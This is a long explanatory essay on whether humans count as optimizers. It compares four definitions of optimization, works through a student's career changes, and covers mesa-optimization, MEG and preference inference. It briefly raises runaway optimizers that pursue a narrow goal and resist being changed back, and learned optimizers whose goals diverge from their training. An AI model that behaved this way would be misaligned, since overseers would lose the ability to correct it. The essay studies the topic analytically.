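# Are humans optimizers? Unstable goals, optimization time and accidental self-modification

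## What it means to call a person an optimizer

An optimizer is a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. The word comes from mathematics and computing, where it means a procedure that searches for the best value of some quantity. Writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence have broadened it to cover anything that reliably brings about a particular kind of result. *Optimization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate has taken place, uses chess as an example. Someone playing Magnus Carlsen can predict who will win far more easily than where he will move next. Whether the word also fits an ordinary person over an ordinary life is disputed, because people make plans and often carry them out, but their goals conflict, lapse and change.

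An imaginary student starts training for medicine at eighteen. For three years, the assumption that she wants to be a doctor predicts most of what she does. She retakes the chemistry exam she failed and turns down a summer tour with her band. At twenty-one she leaves for music, and at thirty she goes back to medicine and qualifies. It is unclear what, if anything, she was optimizing.

A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, toward which a system directs its behaviour. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the student gives 10 to a life as a doctor, 7 to a life as a musician and 0 to failing at either. She can only choose which career to attempt, so under standard decision theory she multiplies each career's number by her chance of succeeding in it to get the expected utility of the attempt. With a 90 percent chance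 of qualifying as a doctor and a 60 percent chance of making a living from music, the expected utility is 9 for medicine and 4.2 for music, so she should choose medicine. If a bad year cuts her chance of qualifying to 30 percent, medicine drops to 3 and she should switch to music, even though her preferences haven't changed. If her chance of qualifying later recovered, that could also explain her return to medicine at thirty.

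So a change of career is poor evidence of a change of goal. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the risks of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a textbook agent revises its expected utilities as it learns about the world but does not change its utility function. Yudkowsky and Soares think people do not work this way. Someone who drives to the same grocery store a hundred times, at first only for the groceries, may grow fond of the drive and miss it after moving to another city. People who once saw nothing wrong with slavery have come to care about the enslaved. In both cases the person's values seem to have changed, and better information about the odds does not explain the change.

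Suppose the student really did stop wanting medicine. Goal stability is how well a system keeps the same goal over time and under disturbance, and hers was modest. Optimization time is how long a system keeps steering toward one goal, and her first attempt at medicine lasted three years. Within those three years, she looks much like an optimizer. Over the full twelve, she does only if we redescribe her goal as something like "a satisfying life", which is loose enough to fit almost any biography.

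She might instead be several agents taking turns. One reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a LessWrong question about hypothetical AIs as general as humans, imagines a woman, Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice has reason to chain the werewolf up or cure herself, or the two might agree to merge into one agent with a compromise goal, because otherwise each wastes effort undoing the other's work. The student did none of this. She signed nothing at eighteen that would have made it ruinous to leave, and at twenty-one she felt no need to bargain with her younger self.

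Alice's cure would be a self-modification, which is a change that an agent makes to its own motives or way of thinking, directly or through a tool, drug or device. Milder self-modifications are common. The student attempts one if she practises scales every morning hoping she will come to enjoy them.

### Optimized for, and optimizing

Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, argues that a system can greatly increase a quantity without optimizing it. His counterexample, which he credits largely to Abram Demski, is a bottle lid, which keeps in water that would otherwise spill or evaporate. If a system optimized a quantity to the extent that the quantity ended up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random, the lid would be optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, because the lid is a rigid object and the optimizing happened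 earlier, in whoever designed it.

He concedes that the lid is an easy case, because "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than any talk of goals. So he adds a second example, his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Nobody would say that it optimizes for money, even though he would die and his bank balance would suffer if it stopped working, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would leave him richer.

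*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the bottle cap to draw a general distinction between what a system has been optimized to do and what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. The paper defines an optimizer by its internal workings: it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap runs no such search. The paper adds that one can always invent an objective on which the cap scores perfectly in every situation, such as "behave exactly as this cap behaves". Such an objective is useless because nothing the cap did could show that it lacked that objective. "A satisfying life" is close to this sort of objective for the student, unless somebody says beforehand which lives would not count.

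According to one reply to Filan, a real optimizer differs from a bottle cap in that it achieves its result in a wider range of circumstances. An ordinary cap stays on the bottle until someone twists it, but a superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on, would stay on while people did their best to remove it. Definitions differ on whether inner search or this outward robustness makes something an optimizer. The student had some of both during her medical years, because she thought about alternatives and a failed exam did not stop her.

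### Why people do not pursue genetic fitness

Natural selection shaped people roughly as the designer shaped the cap. Genes spread when they help their carriers leave copies of them, either through the carriers' own children or through relatives who share those genes. Biologists call the combined measure inclusive genetic fitness. It weights relatives by closeness, so a child counts for a half and a first cousin for an eighth. People don't spend their lives pursuing this quantity, so being optimized for something is not the same as optimizing for it.

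In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides described organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and it keeps operating whether or not it still helps. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the difference with food. If taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

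In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky uses the taste bud as an example. It evolved over a long history in which ancestors who liked sugar and fat, then scarce, had more descendants. Today it is a molecular sensor wired to circuitry that makes a person want more of what they have just eaten. Where chocolate is cheap, this may lead to weight gain, fewer dates and fewer children, the reverse of the pattern that produced the taste bud. A person contains the sensor and its wiring, but the ancestral history is not in them as a purpose, just as a screwdriver does not contain its designer's intention to drive screws.

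A person still differs from a bottle cap because, according to Hubinger and colleagues, human brains search for ways to reach goals, which is how people came to build computers. A plant, by contrast, mostly carries out heuristics that selection has already chosen. Scott Alexander gives an everyday example of such search in Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out that he could satisfy it by opening a fridge and eating Swiss cheese. He also wants children, because he likes them and feels some vague obligation. He isn't trying to maximize his fitness, since he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

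Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, asks readers to test the claim by considering whether they would accept two offers. The first would replace their enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that serves the same evolutionary function by calculation, with adjustments to keep them as attractive to mates. The second would kill them now and rearrange their atoms into something that maximized the spread of their genes. A fitness maximizer should find the second offer close to the best anyone could make. Soares concedes that no small psychological change would greatly raise a person's fitness, since selection would probably have found it already. In a less extreme example, he says that most parents would not stop loving a child who gave up having a genome.

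Shoshannah Tekofsky objected in the discussion under Soares's post, and then in an essay, *Some humans are fitness maximizers*. She knew people who made every major decision with the number and quality of their offspring in mind, and she suspected that the surgery Soares described repelled readers because it was surgery. She argued that most would take a pill that made healthy food taste wonderful. One commenter agreed that he would, but to lose weight and live more pleasantly; he had not thought about having more children, so taking the pill would not show that a person is maximizing fitness.

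The behavioural evidence also went against Tekofsky, though less clearly than her critics first thought. If men were optimizing for fitness, they would pay sperm banks to take their sperm, but the banks pay them. Another commenter, Martin Randall, pointed out that banks accept perhaps 1 to 10 percent of applicants and that customers pass over many of those, so the low number of donors is weaker evidence than it seems. Tekofsky cited fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm, but one reply noted that none of them seems to have spent his considerable savings on surrogates, which would have required only money. The reply I find hardest to answer concerned her own pregnancy, during which she came to see herself more as part of an organism that spans generations.

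A fitness maximizer would not have needed this shift, because she would already have cared about her cousins and their children in proportion to the genes they shared with her. The shift looks like the onset of maternal attachment, which selection favoured but which is not itself a concern for gene counts.

Tekofsky withdrew her claim, explaining that she had used "optimizer" to mean someone doing their best with the options and fears they have. That usage has some merit. A commenter imagined a man of average intelligence who, because of a mutation, cared only about reproduction. He might overlook sperm banks for years, but if he gave up sex for good as soon as someone told him about them, "maximizer" would fairly describe his motives, whatever his results. Real people with large families would not react that way.

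Demographers also disagree about whether small modern families are a failure of fitness at all. On the "adaptive lag" hypothesis, one of several that *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares, contraception has separated sex from reproduction, and selection never shaped people to choose an optimal family size. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that many evolutionary demographers have argued instead that having fewer children and investing more in each may be adaptive under some economic conditions. Even if they are right, that would only show how well behaviour matches fitness, and something can match its purpose very well without being an optimizer, as the bottle cap does.

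Selection also could not have installed the goal directly because, as Yudkowsky observes in *Thou Art Godshatter*, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Quintin Pope, in the discussion under Soares's post, adds that selection could act on how brains learn and what they find rewarding, but not on the values a person forms within a lifetime. The comparison between selection and a designer also has limits. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising*, notes that biologists have not formally established that selection makes individuals act even as if they maximized inclusive fitness, and Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an evocative analogy.

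### Three senses of "accidental optimizer"

If people optimize for things nobody chose for them, "accidental optimizers" is a natural name for them, but the phrase has at least three meanings.

aysajan (2021), in *Accidental Optimizers*, uses it for people whose habits happen to succeed by some criterion. Look only at professors who won tenure, and they will turn out to be good at gathering citations and working with famous colleagues, including those who never set out to do either. The post sorts cases by two questions: does the agent intend to optimize, and does it in fact do so?

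| | No intention to optimize | Intention to optimize |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizes in fact | Accidental optimizer: a graduate who chose computer science without thinking of the job market and got a good job | Deliberate optimizer: a founder whose companies succeed in several fields |
| Does not optimize | Accidental non-optimizer: a rock lying still | Deliberate non-optimizer: a student who took a business degree for the money and earned less than the computer scientists |

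aysajan proposes telling luck from intention by changing the setting. A chief executive who does well at one company but then fails at two others in different industries probably stumbled on habits that suited the first. A commenter objected that the verdict depends on how wide a range of settings the observer chooses to test, so it reflects the observer's interests as much as the executive. aysajan replied that deliberate strategies should still carry over better. That may be true, but a determined executive can also fail in an industry she does not understand. The table also fits badly with the bottle cap example. Under Hubinger and colleagues' usage, the disappointed business student is an unsuccessful optimizer, while the lucky graduate was not optimizing for a job at all.

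An optimizer can also be accidental in a different sense, when the process that produced it was not intended to produce a goal-seeker. Filan worries about programmers who unknowingly write code that contains an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call unintended optimization. Human brains are the obvious precedent, but natural selection has no intentions, so every mind it produces is accidental in this sense.

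Calling a person an optimizer can also mean that they have turned themselves into a maximizer without meaning to. Alex Flint described a weak form of this in a comment on Soares's post. He wrote that many people start adult life wrongly believing that money is what they ultimately value, and that by the end they have acted on this belief so consistently that it has become closer to true. He added that nobody completes this change, and he offered no data. An accidental self-modification is a change an agent makes to itself that alters its goals in a way it did not intend or foresee. The extreme result would be a runaway optimizer, an agent that pursues one narrow goal with growing means and resists being changed back. Later sections examine this possibility.

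It is not obvious that anyone would deliberately become more like a utility maximizer. The LessWrong question *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer?* asks whether people would make more progress toward their goals if they modified themselves into utility maximizers and, if so, why they don't. This raises the questions of whether people are already optimizers, with goals that last three years or thirty, and whether self-modification, intended or not, could make them optimizers to a dangerous degree.

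## Four definitions of an optimizer, applied to people

Whether the student who left medicine for music was an optimizer depends on which of four common definitions is used. One concerns what goes on inside a person's head, another how well the person recovers from setbacks, a third how unlikely the person's successes are, and a fourth how much it helps an observer to assume that the person has a goal. All four give the same answer for Magnus Carlsen in the middle of a chess game, but they give different answers for ordinary people and over longer stretches of life.

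### Searching for the best option

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Two people could behave identically for years even if only one of them were an optimizer, because she compared her options against a goal while the other followed good habits.

The paper classes human brains as mesa-optimizers, meaning optimizers produced by another optimizer (here natural selection), and it distinguishes "the objective function stored in the human brain" from natural selection's objective.

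None of this shows that a brain stores an objective function, and several readers doubted that it does. According to the LessWrong post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, people are clearly not mesa-optimizers, because most of their optimizing is implicit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that presumably no part of the brain encodes an objective that the person then tries to maximize. He noted that the post followed a conversation with him and so was not independent evidence. Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, asks what a human brain represents explicitly, "if anything".

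The discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* gives the reasons. A brain making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most. Habit and association have already ruled out the rest, so most of the selection happens before any comparison starts. It is also easy to mistake rules for search. A small neural network in a computer game with chests and keys appears to rank its moves by how many keys they will bring, but it follows a simple rule of heading for a key if one is in sight and otherwise moving along the wall.

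Whether people fit this definition depends largely on what "explicit" means. One commenter suggested that the comparing stage may matter most, even if it contributes little on any one occasion, because it keeps retraining the habits. The commenter also suggested that the objective could be stored in the connection strengths of some network of neurons. The reply was that an objective is explicit only if someone could extract it easily, and that extracting a consistent one from a brain will be very difficult. This reply is awkward because it makes the answer depend on the skill of whoever is looking, whereas the definition was meant to concern only the system's internal structure.

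Another commenter pointed out that people sometimes search explicitly, for example when they are trying to get out of debt. They may list what they owe, what they could sell and what they could live without, and look for the combination that clears the balance soonest. The critic accepted that writing out the options with their costs and taking the cheapest would count. But walking around, finding food, talking to people and going to work are more typical of human behavior.

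The commenter who had brought up debt answered with an example of three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, and she eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as this helps her get out. Carol reads and socializes, and would leave if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for twenty-three hours a day. He spends half an hour, in scattered moments, watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and another half hour before he goes to sleep thinking hard about how to break out. Bob spends 96 percent of his time like Carol, but a prison architect should plan for him as if he were Alice. Five layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time have a 99.999 percent chance of holding Carol, because all five would have to fail by chance, but Bob will arrange for them to fail together.

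This is a good answer to anyone who thinks search matters only if people do it all day, but it does less to show that a single objective guides all of a person's searches. The debtor who spends Sunday evening minimizing her interest payments may spend Monday evening choosing a holiday by quite different standards. She could be one optimizer with a very complicated objective or a person who runs many small optimizations, and the definition doesn't settle which. Laboratory experiments can test whether people plan ahead, but they bear less directly on whether one objective ranks all their plans. Hubinger and colleagues simply assume that search brings enough structure for a coherent objective, though they acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient. In the discussion of the post, one of them was happy to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers,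 and cared instead about the point that an agent's goals can differ from the standard by which some process selected it.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. It grants that people optimize for wealth, status and metrics, but distinguishes this from "constitutive" optimization, in which an optimizing process determines every change in the system's state. People don't meet this definition because selection left them with mechanisms that run on their own logic, such as prefrontal circuits that let a person override an immediate reward. Bob, during his half hour of plotting, meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition but not this one. Almost anything with a body would also fail to meet it, so the stricter definition is a poor guide to which people to worry about.

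Ngo's own proposal is to drop the yes-or-no question and grade six abilities:

- awareness of oneself as part of the world
- planning over a wide range of possible actions
- choosing plans by the value of their outcomes
- sensitivity to effects that are large or far off
- internal unity behind a single plan
- flexibility when circumstances change

People do well on some of these, but they don't choose purely by outcomes, because they often follow rules regardless of the results. They also lack unity when they are in conflict with themselves or their goals change a lot over time. The student would score high on planning and flexibility but low on unity across the twelve years.

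### Recovering from disturbance

In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A configuration is one complete arrangement of the system's parts, and Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction. The definition sets no conditions on the system's internal structure. A ball in a valley qualifies, since it can start anywhere on the slopes and will end at the bottom. Flint treats the ball and the valley together as the system and doesn't identify which part is doing the optimizing.

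A less trivial example is a short computer program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. At each step it moves the guess, x, slightly in whichever direction reduces (x² − 2)². Starting at 1 with a step size of 0.001, it next guesses 1.004 and gradually rises to 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 partway through, the next guess is 4.54, and the program works its way back down to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference. Flint slightly overstates the program's robustness by writing as though it could recover from any overwritten value, when it can recover only from some. A guess of −1 would send it to −1.414, which also squares to 2.

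His human example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, power, building materials, a blueprint, and suitable instructions and incentives to build the house. The basin of attraction contains all the arrangements of materials and living builders from which the builders could still finish the house, and the target set contains the arrangements in which a house matching the blueprint is standing. If someone sneaks in at night, knocks down some walls and moves the timber, the builders will find the timber the next morning and rebuild the walls. Only a much larger disturbance, which killed the builders or destroyed the materials, would stop them.

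Flint describes such systems by three quantities. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large. Duality is how cleanly an observer can divide the system into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. Retargetability is whether a tiny change could give the system a different target while leaving it just as much an optimizing system. A robot that moves a vase has high duality, and an engineer could give it a new destination by changing a few entries in its memory. A tree has no separate part that does the growing, and changing the shape of the leaves it grows would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

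The building site has high duality because the builders are separate from the bricks. It is also extremely retargetable, since moving a few lines on the blueprint would lead the builders to put up a different house with the same skill.

Flint considers only disturbances to the bricks. Suppose instead that one builder wakes up with no interest in the house and a strong wish to build a boat. The house still goes up, because the foreman argues with him, his pay depends on the house, and his colleagues can manage without him if he leaves. If all the builders wake up wanting a boat, they might still finish the house for the money. But if whoever pays them also switches to the boat, they will build a boat and replace any plank that an intruder removes in the night. The site has then moved from one basin to another, although the builders are as capable as before.

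So people can be very robust to changes in their circumstances and much less robust to changes in what they want. The house's stability as a target also depends a good deal on things outside any builder's head. Flint had to include the blueprint and the incentives in the chamber, and these, together with the other builders, kept the target fixed when one builder's wishes changed. The student had less of this support. She dealt with her failed chemistry exam, which was a change in circumstances, like a moved brick. When her wishes changed at twenty-one, she had no contract or foreman to pull them back. She returned to medicine nine years later, which might count as a very slow recovery, depending on how much time one allows.

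The most damaging objection to this definition is that the observer's choice of configurations can decide whether a system counts as an optimizer and how strong it looks. One commenter imagined a system with 100 possible states and one target state, then added to its description ten on-off switches that always reset themselves to zero. The system now has 102,400 possible states and still one target, so it looks like a far stronger optimizer, although it has become no better at anything. Another reader pointed to a satellite, which is not an optimizing system for its orbit because it does not return there after a push. But drag slowly pulls it down, so it is an optimizing system for ending up as scrap on the ground. If engineers fit rockets that hold it in orbit, the rockets are part of the optimizing system when the target is the orbit and a disturbance when the target is scrap on the ground.

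We can redescribe the student's case in the same way. She was robust for three years if the configurations cover only her exam results, her money and where she lives, but fragile if they also cover what she wants. If the target is "whatever she currently wants", she is robust again, but so is almost anyone. The commenter with the switches suggested using the simplest adequate description, but conceded that observers might still disagree. For a person, a more practical remedy is to specify the target and the disturbances in advance, as in "She will qualify by thirty-five, even if she fails exams or runs out of money", which could turn out to be false.

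Flint's definition also has trouble with goals that have no target state. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible will want to go faster at any speed, and many people seem to want money in the same way. Several of Flint's readers therefore proposed replacing the target set with a ranking or a utility function. Others objected that the definition requires time, since nobody can see convergence in a single snapshot.

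### Getting an improbable result

Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), does use a ranking. It starts from the outcome. List everything that could have happened, rank the list by the agent's preferences, and find what fraction of it is at least as good as what did happen. A smaller fraction means that the agent hit a smaller target. The measure expresses this in bits, where each additional bit stands for a target half the size:

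optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the example of someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so this is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization power. The best outcome would be 3 bits and the worst would be zero.

Suppose the student can choose from eight careers and becomes a doctor. She has achieved 3 bits by her ranking at eighteen, when medicine came first. If she ranked medicine fifth at twenty-one, the same career is worth only log₂(8 ÷ 5), or about 0.7 bits, by that later ranking. The measure requires a known preference ordering, so when someone's preferences change, an observer has to decide which ordering to use. Some people may not have one at all. If she prefers medicine to music, music to law and law to medicine, the number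 of careers at least as good as medicine is undefined.

Yudkowsky raises the problem of unknown preferences himself. Suppose someone flips a coin thirty times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. If a mind had wanted exactly that string, producing it would count as 30 bits of optimization, so an observer needs some reason to think that no mind did. His answer is that an observer should attribute preferences and abilities to something only if doing so shortens the whole description of the evidence. The observer uses some of the evidence to infer what the agent wants and some to infer how capable it is, then checks whether those two guesses predict the rest. For a coin that always lands heads, saying what the coin wants is no shorter than saying "it always lands heads". "She wants to be a doctor" does shorten the description, because it accounts for the repeated exam, the cancelled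 tour and much else in those three years.

He also requires that there be no better description without goals. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of people as wanting anything, because it could follow mechanically how their brains work. Whether a person counts as an optimizer therefore depends partly on how much the observer knows. Some readers objected that an algorithm does not stop optimizing when its programmer works out where it will end up. One defender replied that the number of bits measures how surprising a result would be if no optimizer were present, and that knowing more changes the surprise without changing the system.

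The other main difficulty is the baseline, because simple counting treats every outcome as equally likely. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Someone who is happy watching television at home has achieved her favourite outcome out of an enormous number, yet few people would call her a powerful optimizer. It helps to replace the count with the probability of a result at least this good if nobody had been trying. She would then score close to zero, because she was probably going to be at home anyway. But the commenter who raised these cases thought that finding the right baseline was most of the problem, since anyone who knows how unlikely a taco is in the desert already knows most of what makes it hard to get.

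The baseline matters a lot when comparing people. If a student from a family of doctors had a one in four chance of ending up in medicine without any special effort, her success is worth 2 bits. If another student's chance was one in thirty-two, the same success is worth 5 bits. An early comment on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals, so a high score may reflect these advantages more than good planning. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a raw number of bits.

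A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it appears. One reader supposed we knew in advance that any optimizer present would score at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits, which chance would match or beat only once in 1,024 tries, would then be evidence that no optimizer was present. Likewise, if a man claims to live only for money, being just fairly well off at fifty counts against his claim.

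### Whether assuming a goal helps prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to something when doing so is useful for predicting what it does. He called this the intentional stance. Whether it is justified doesn't depend on what is inside the system, and it is a matter of degree, because attributing beliefs and goals can be more or less useful.

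*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Its main example measures how goal-directed a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it 80 percent of the time.

The calculation needs a model of how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. To avoid assuming that it is perfect, MacDermott and colleagues consider a whole range of mice, from hopeless to infallible. At each level of success they choose the behaviour with the highest entropy, which means the most random behaviour that still gets the cheese that often. This keeps them from building in any assumptions except that the mouse wants cheese. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the probability of going the right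 way is

e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse guesses, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The value that best fits this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or exactly 0.8.

We then compare this model with pure guessing. A standard way to score a prediction is to take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A correct prediction made with certainty scores 0, and worse predictions score lower. The cheese-seeking model scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, the 80 percent of the time that the mouse goes the right way, and ln 0.2, or −1.61, the rest of the time, for an average of −0.50. A model that treats the mouse's choice as a coin toss scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, every time. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. A nat is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. A mouse that always found the cheese would score the maximum of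 0.69, so a mouse that is right 80 percent of the time gets little more than a quarter of the possible score. A mouse that was right 95 percent of the time would get 0.49.

A person can have a score too, at least in principle. Suppose the student chooses each free evening between studying and playing with her band, and she studies on 80 percent of them. Assuming that she wants good marks then gives her a score of 0.19 nats per evening. The scores add up, so a longer run of decisions can provide more evidence. If her goal changes partway through, the result depends on which evenings one includes.

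MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of forty squares with a cliff along one edge. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. The score also fell when they kept the agent's behaviour optimal but made the goal easier by extending the target from one square to more squares along the edge of the grid. Reaching a goal is weak evidence that anyone was aiming for it when many ways of behaving would reach it, which is the problem with explaining the student's behaviour as aiming for "a satisfying life".

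Oddly, a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also has a MEG of 0.19 for the goal of obtaining it, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as strongly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance, but they leave this out for simplicity.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such number can be objective. One of their objections is about granularity. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and it is very hard in general to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition. They also consider a variant with no cheese, where no behaviour can obtain it, so wandering about looks the same as searching for it. In another variant, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way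 it turns.

The last two examples are weak objections. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that an agent scores zero for anything it can't affect, and they say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean there is no goal. The granularity problem is more serious, and they concede much of it. A score depends on which variables the observer chooses. If the observer allows goals about the agent's own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, including the earlier bottle cap, whose goal was to behave like a bottle cap.

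Rajcic and Søgaard's example that applies most strongly to people involves two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and its decision depends on what it thinks the first mouse expects of it. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable, and people face the same problem constantly because they live among other people. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it. They are still open to treating goals as useful heuristics, provided that users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, still considers precise definitions of goal and belief worth looking for, and accepts that agency comes in degrees.

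One LessWrong commenter made a more direct challenge, arguing that beyond a very coarse level it is a mistake to picture people as goal-directed agents with some biases added. The commenter said that almost everything people do is repeated day after day, so their tendencies predict their behavior better than their goals do.

MEG cannot settle this, because it compares a goal only with random behaviour. That is enough in the corridor, where the cheese moves, because a mouse with a habit of turning left would find it half the time and score zero. But the student's library is in the same place every evening, so she scores as high if she goes there out of habit as if she goes there to become a doctor. Habit and purpose predict different behaviour when circumstances change. Her goal, unlike her habits, predicted that she would sign up for the chemistry exam a second time. The commenter may well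 be right about most hours of most days, but the remaining hours include many of the decisions that people care about, as the example of Bob in his cell also showed.

### Telling goals from mistakes

The mouse that flees the cheese might hate cheese and be good at avoiding it, or love cheese and be terrible at finding it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is never enough to decide between explanations like these.

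Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation. A planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the behaviour no matter what reward function it gets.

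Applied to the student's three years of medicine, the theorem leaves all of these explanations standing:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To become a doctor | Sensibly, with some lapses | Studies most evenings |
| Nothing at all | By fixed rules that happen to produce these actions | The same |
| To perform each of these actions for its own sake | Perfectly, one moment at a time | The same |
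| Not to become a doctor | By mistaking the worst option for the best, with some lapses | The same |

Observing her for longer would not help, because the explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation she could be in. Asking her would not help either, since her answer is more behaviour that they all predict. This ambiguity is worse than the familiar one about perfectly rational agents, where an observer can rule out the remaining candidates by watching the agent in enough different environments.

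Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation favours the last three, even though they seem silly. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward function must be at least about as complex as the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. If it takes 1,000 symbols to describe everything the student would do, no explanation can be much shorter than that. "She wants nothing and follows these rules" takes only a few symbols more, so it is close to the minimum. They argue that the sensible explanation will be longer, since it also contains information about which of her actions were mistakes. The explanation that she wants the opposite is about as long as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs.

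They acknowledge a loophole in the theorem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single symbol. They therefore claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, and nobody has a precise account of what makes a language reasonable. This weakens the theorem somewhat as mathematics, but it is hard to see how anyone could pick a language that shortens the sensible explanation without already knowing which explanation is sensible.

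People constantly interpret one another's behaviour and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions because nobody could derive them from observation alone. Ngo similarly argues that Dennett's intentional stance works only for someone who already has a good idea of which goals are likely. People have that idea about other people. For example, they assume without noticing it that a student who retakes an exam probably wants to pass.

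The result matters most for the definitions that depend on what someone wants. Yudkowsky's measure in bits requires a preference ranking, which behaviour alone does not supply. MEG avoids part of the problem by measuring how closely the mouse's behaviour tracks the cheese, without determining whether the mouse loves or hates it. Flint's definition does not mention wants, so the builders are still an optimizing system for a house even if they all dislike houses.

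A definition based on internal search seems to fare better, because the theorem concerns behaviour and an investigator could look inside the head. But recognizing a goal there may also be hard. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. This may be due more to the programs than to the networks, and a brain is very different from a simple neural network. Still, the result is some evidence that a system can pursue a goal without containing anything an outsider could easily recognize as that goal.

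The four definitions give these verdicts on people:

| Definition | Is a person an optimizer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | At times, as when planning a way out of debt. Over a whole life, only if one objective ranks all the plans, which nobody has shown | It is unclear what would count as an explicit objective in a brain |
| Robust convergence (Flint) | Often, when the disturbance is to bricks or exam results. Much less when it is to the person's wishes | The choice of configurations can decide the answer |
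| Improbable outcomes (Yudkowsky) | Yes, by some number of bits, for a person with a known and consistent ranking | It needs a ranking and a baseline, and a change in either changes the score |
| Predictive usefulness (MacDermott and colleagues) | To a degree, which varies with the goal and the decisions examined | A habit can score as highly as a goal, and avoiding something as highly as seeking it |

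## How long a goal must last

The student looks like an optimizer over her first three years of medicine, but much less so over all twelve. MEG, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour, shows how much the choice of period can matter.

### Ten choices and a change of mind

Suppose the student makes ten choices, each between something that would help her become a doctor and something that would help her band. She picks medicine the first five times and music the next five. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss a case like this, so the arithmetic below is this report's own application of their formula.

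As with the mouse, each two-way choice can add at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the score. Her scores are:

| Choices examined | Assumed goal | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| First five | Medicine | 5 ln 2 = 3.47 |
| Last five | Music | 5 ln 2 = 3.47 |
| All ten | Medicine throughout, or music throughout | 0 |
| All ten | Medicine for five choices, then music | 10 ln 2 = 6.93 |

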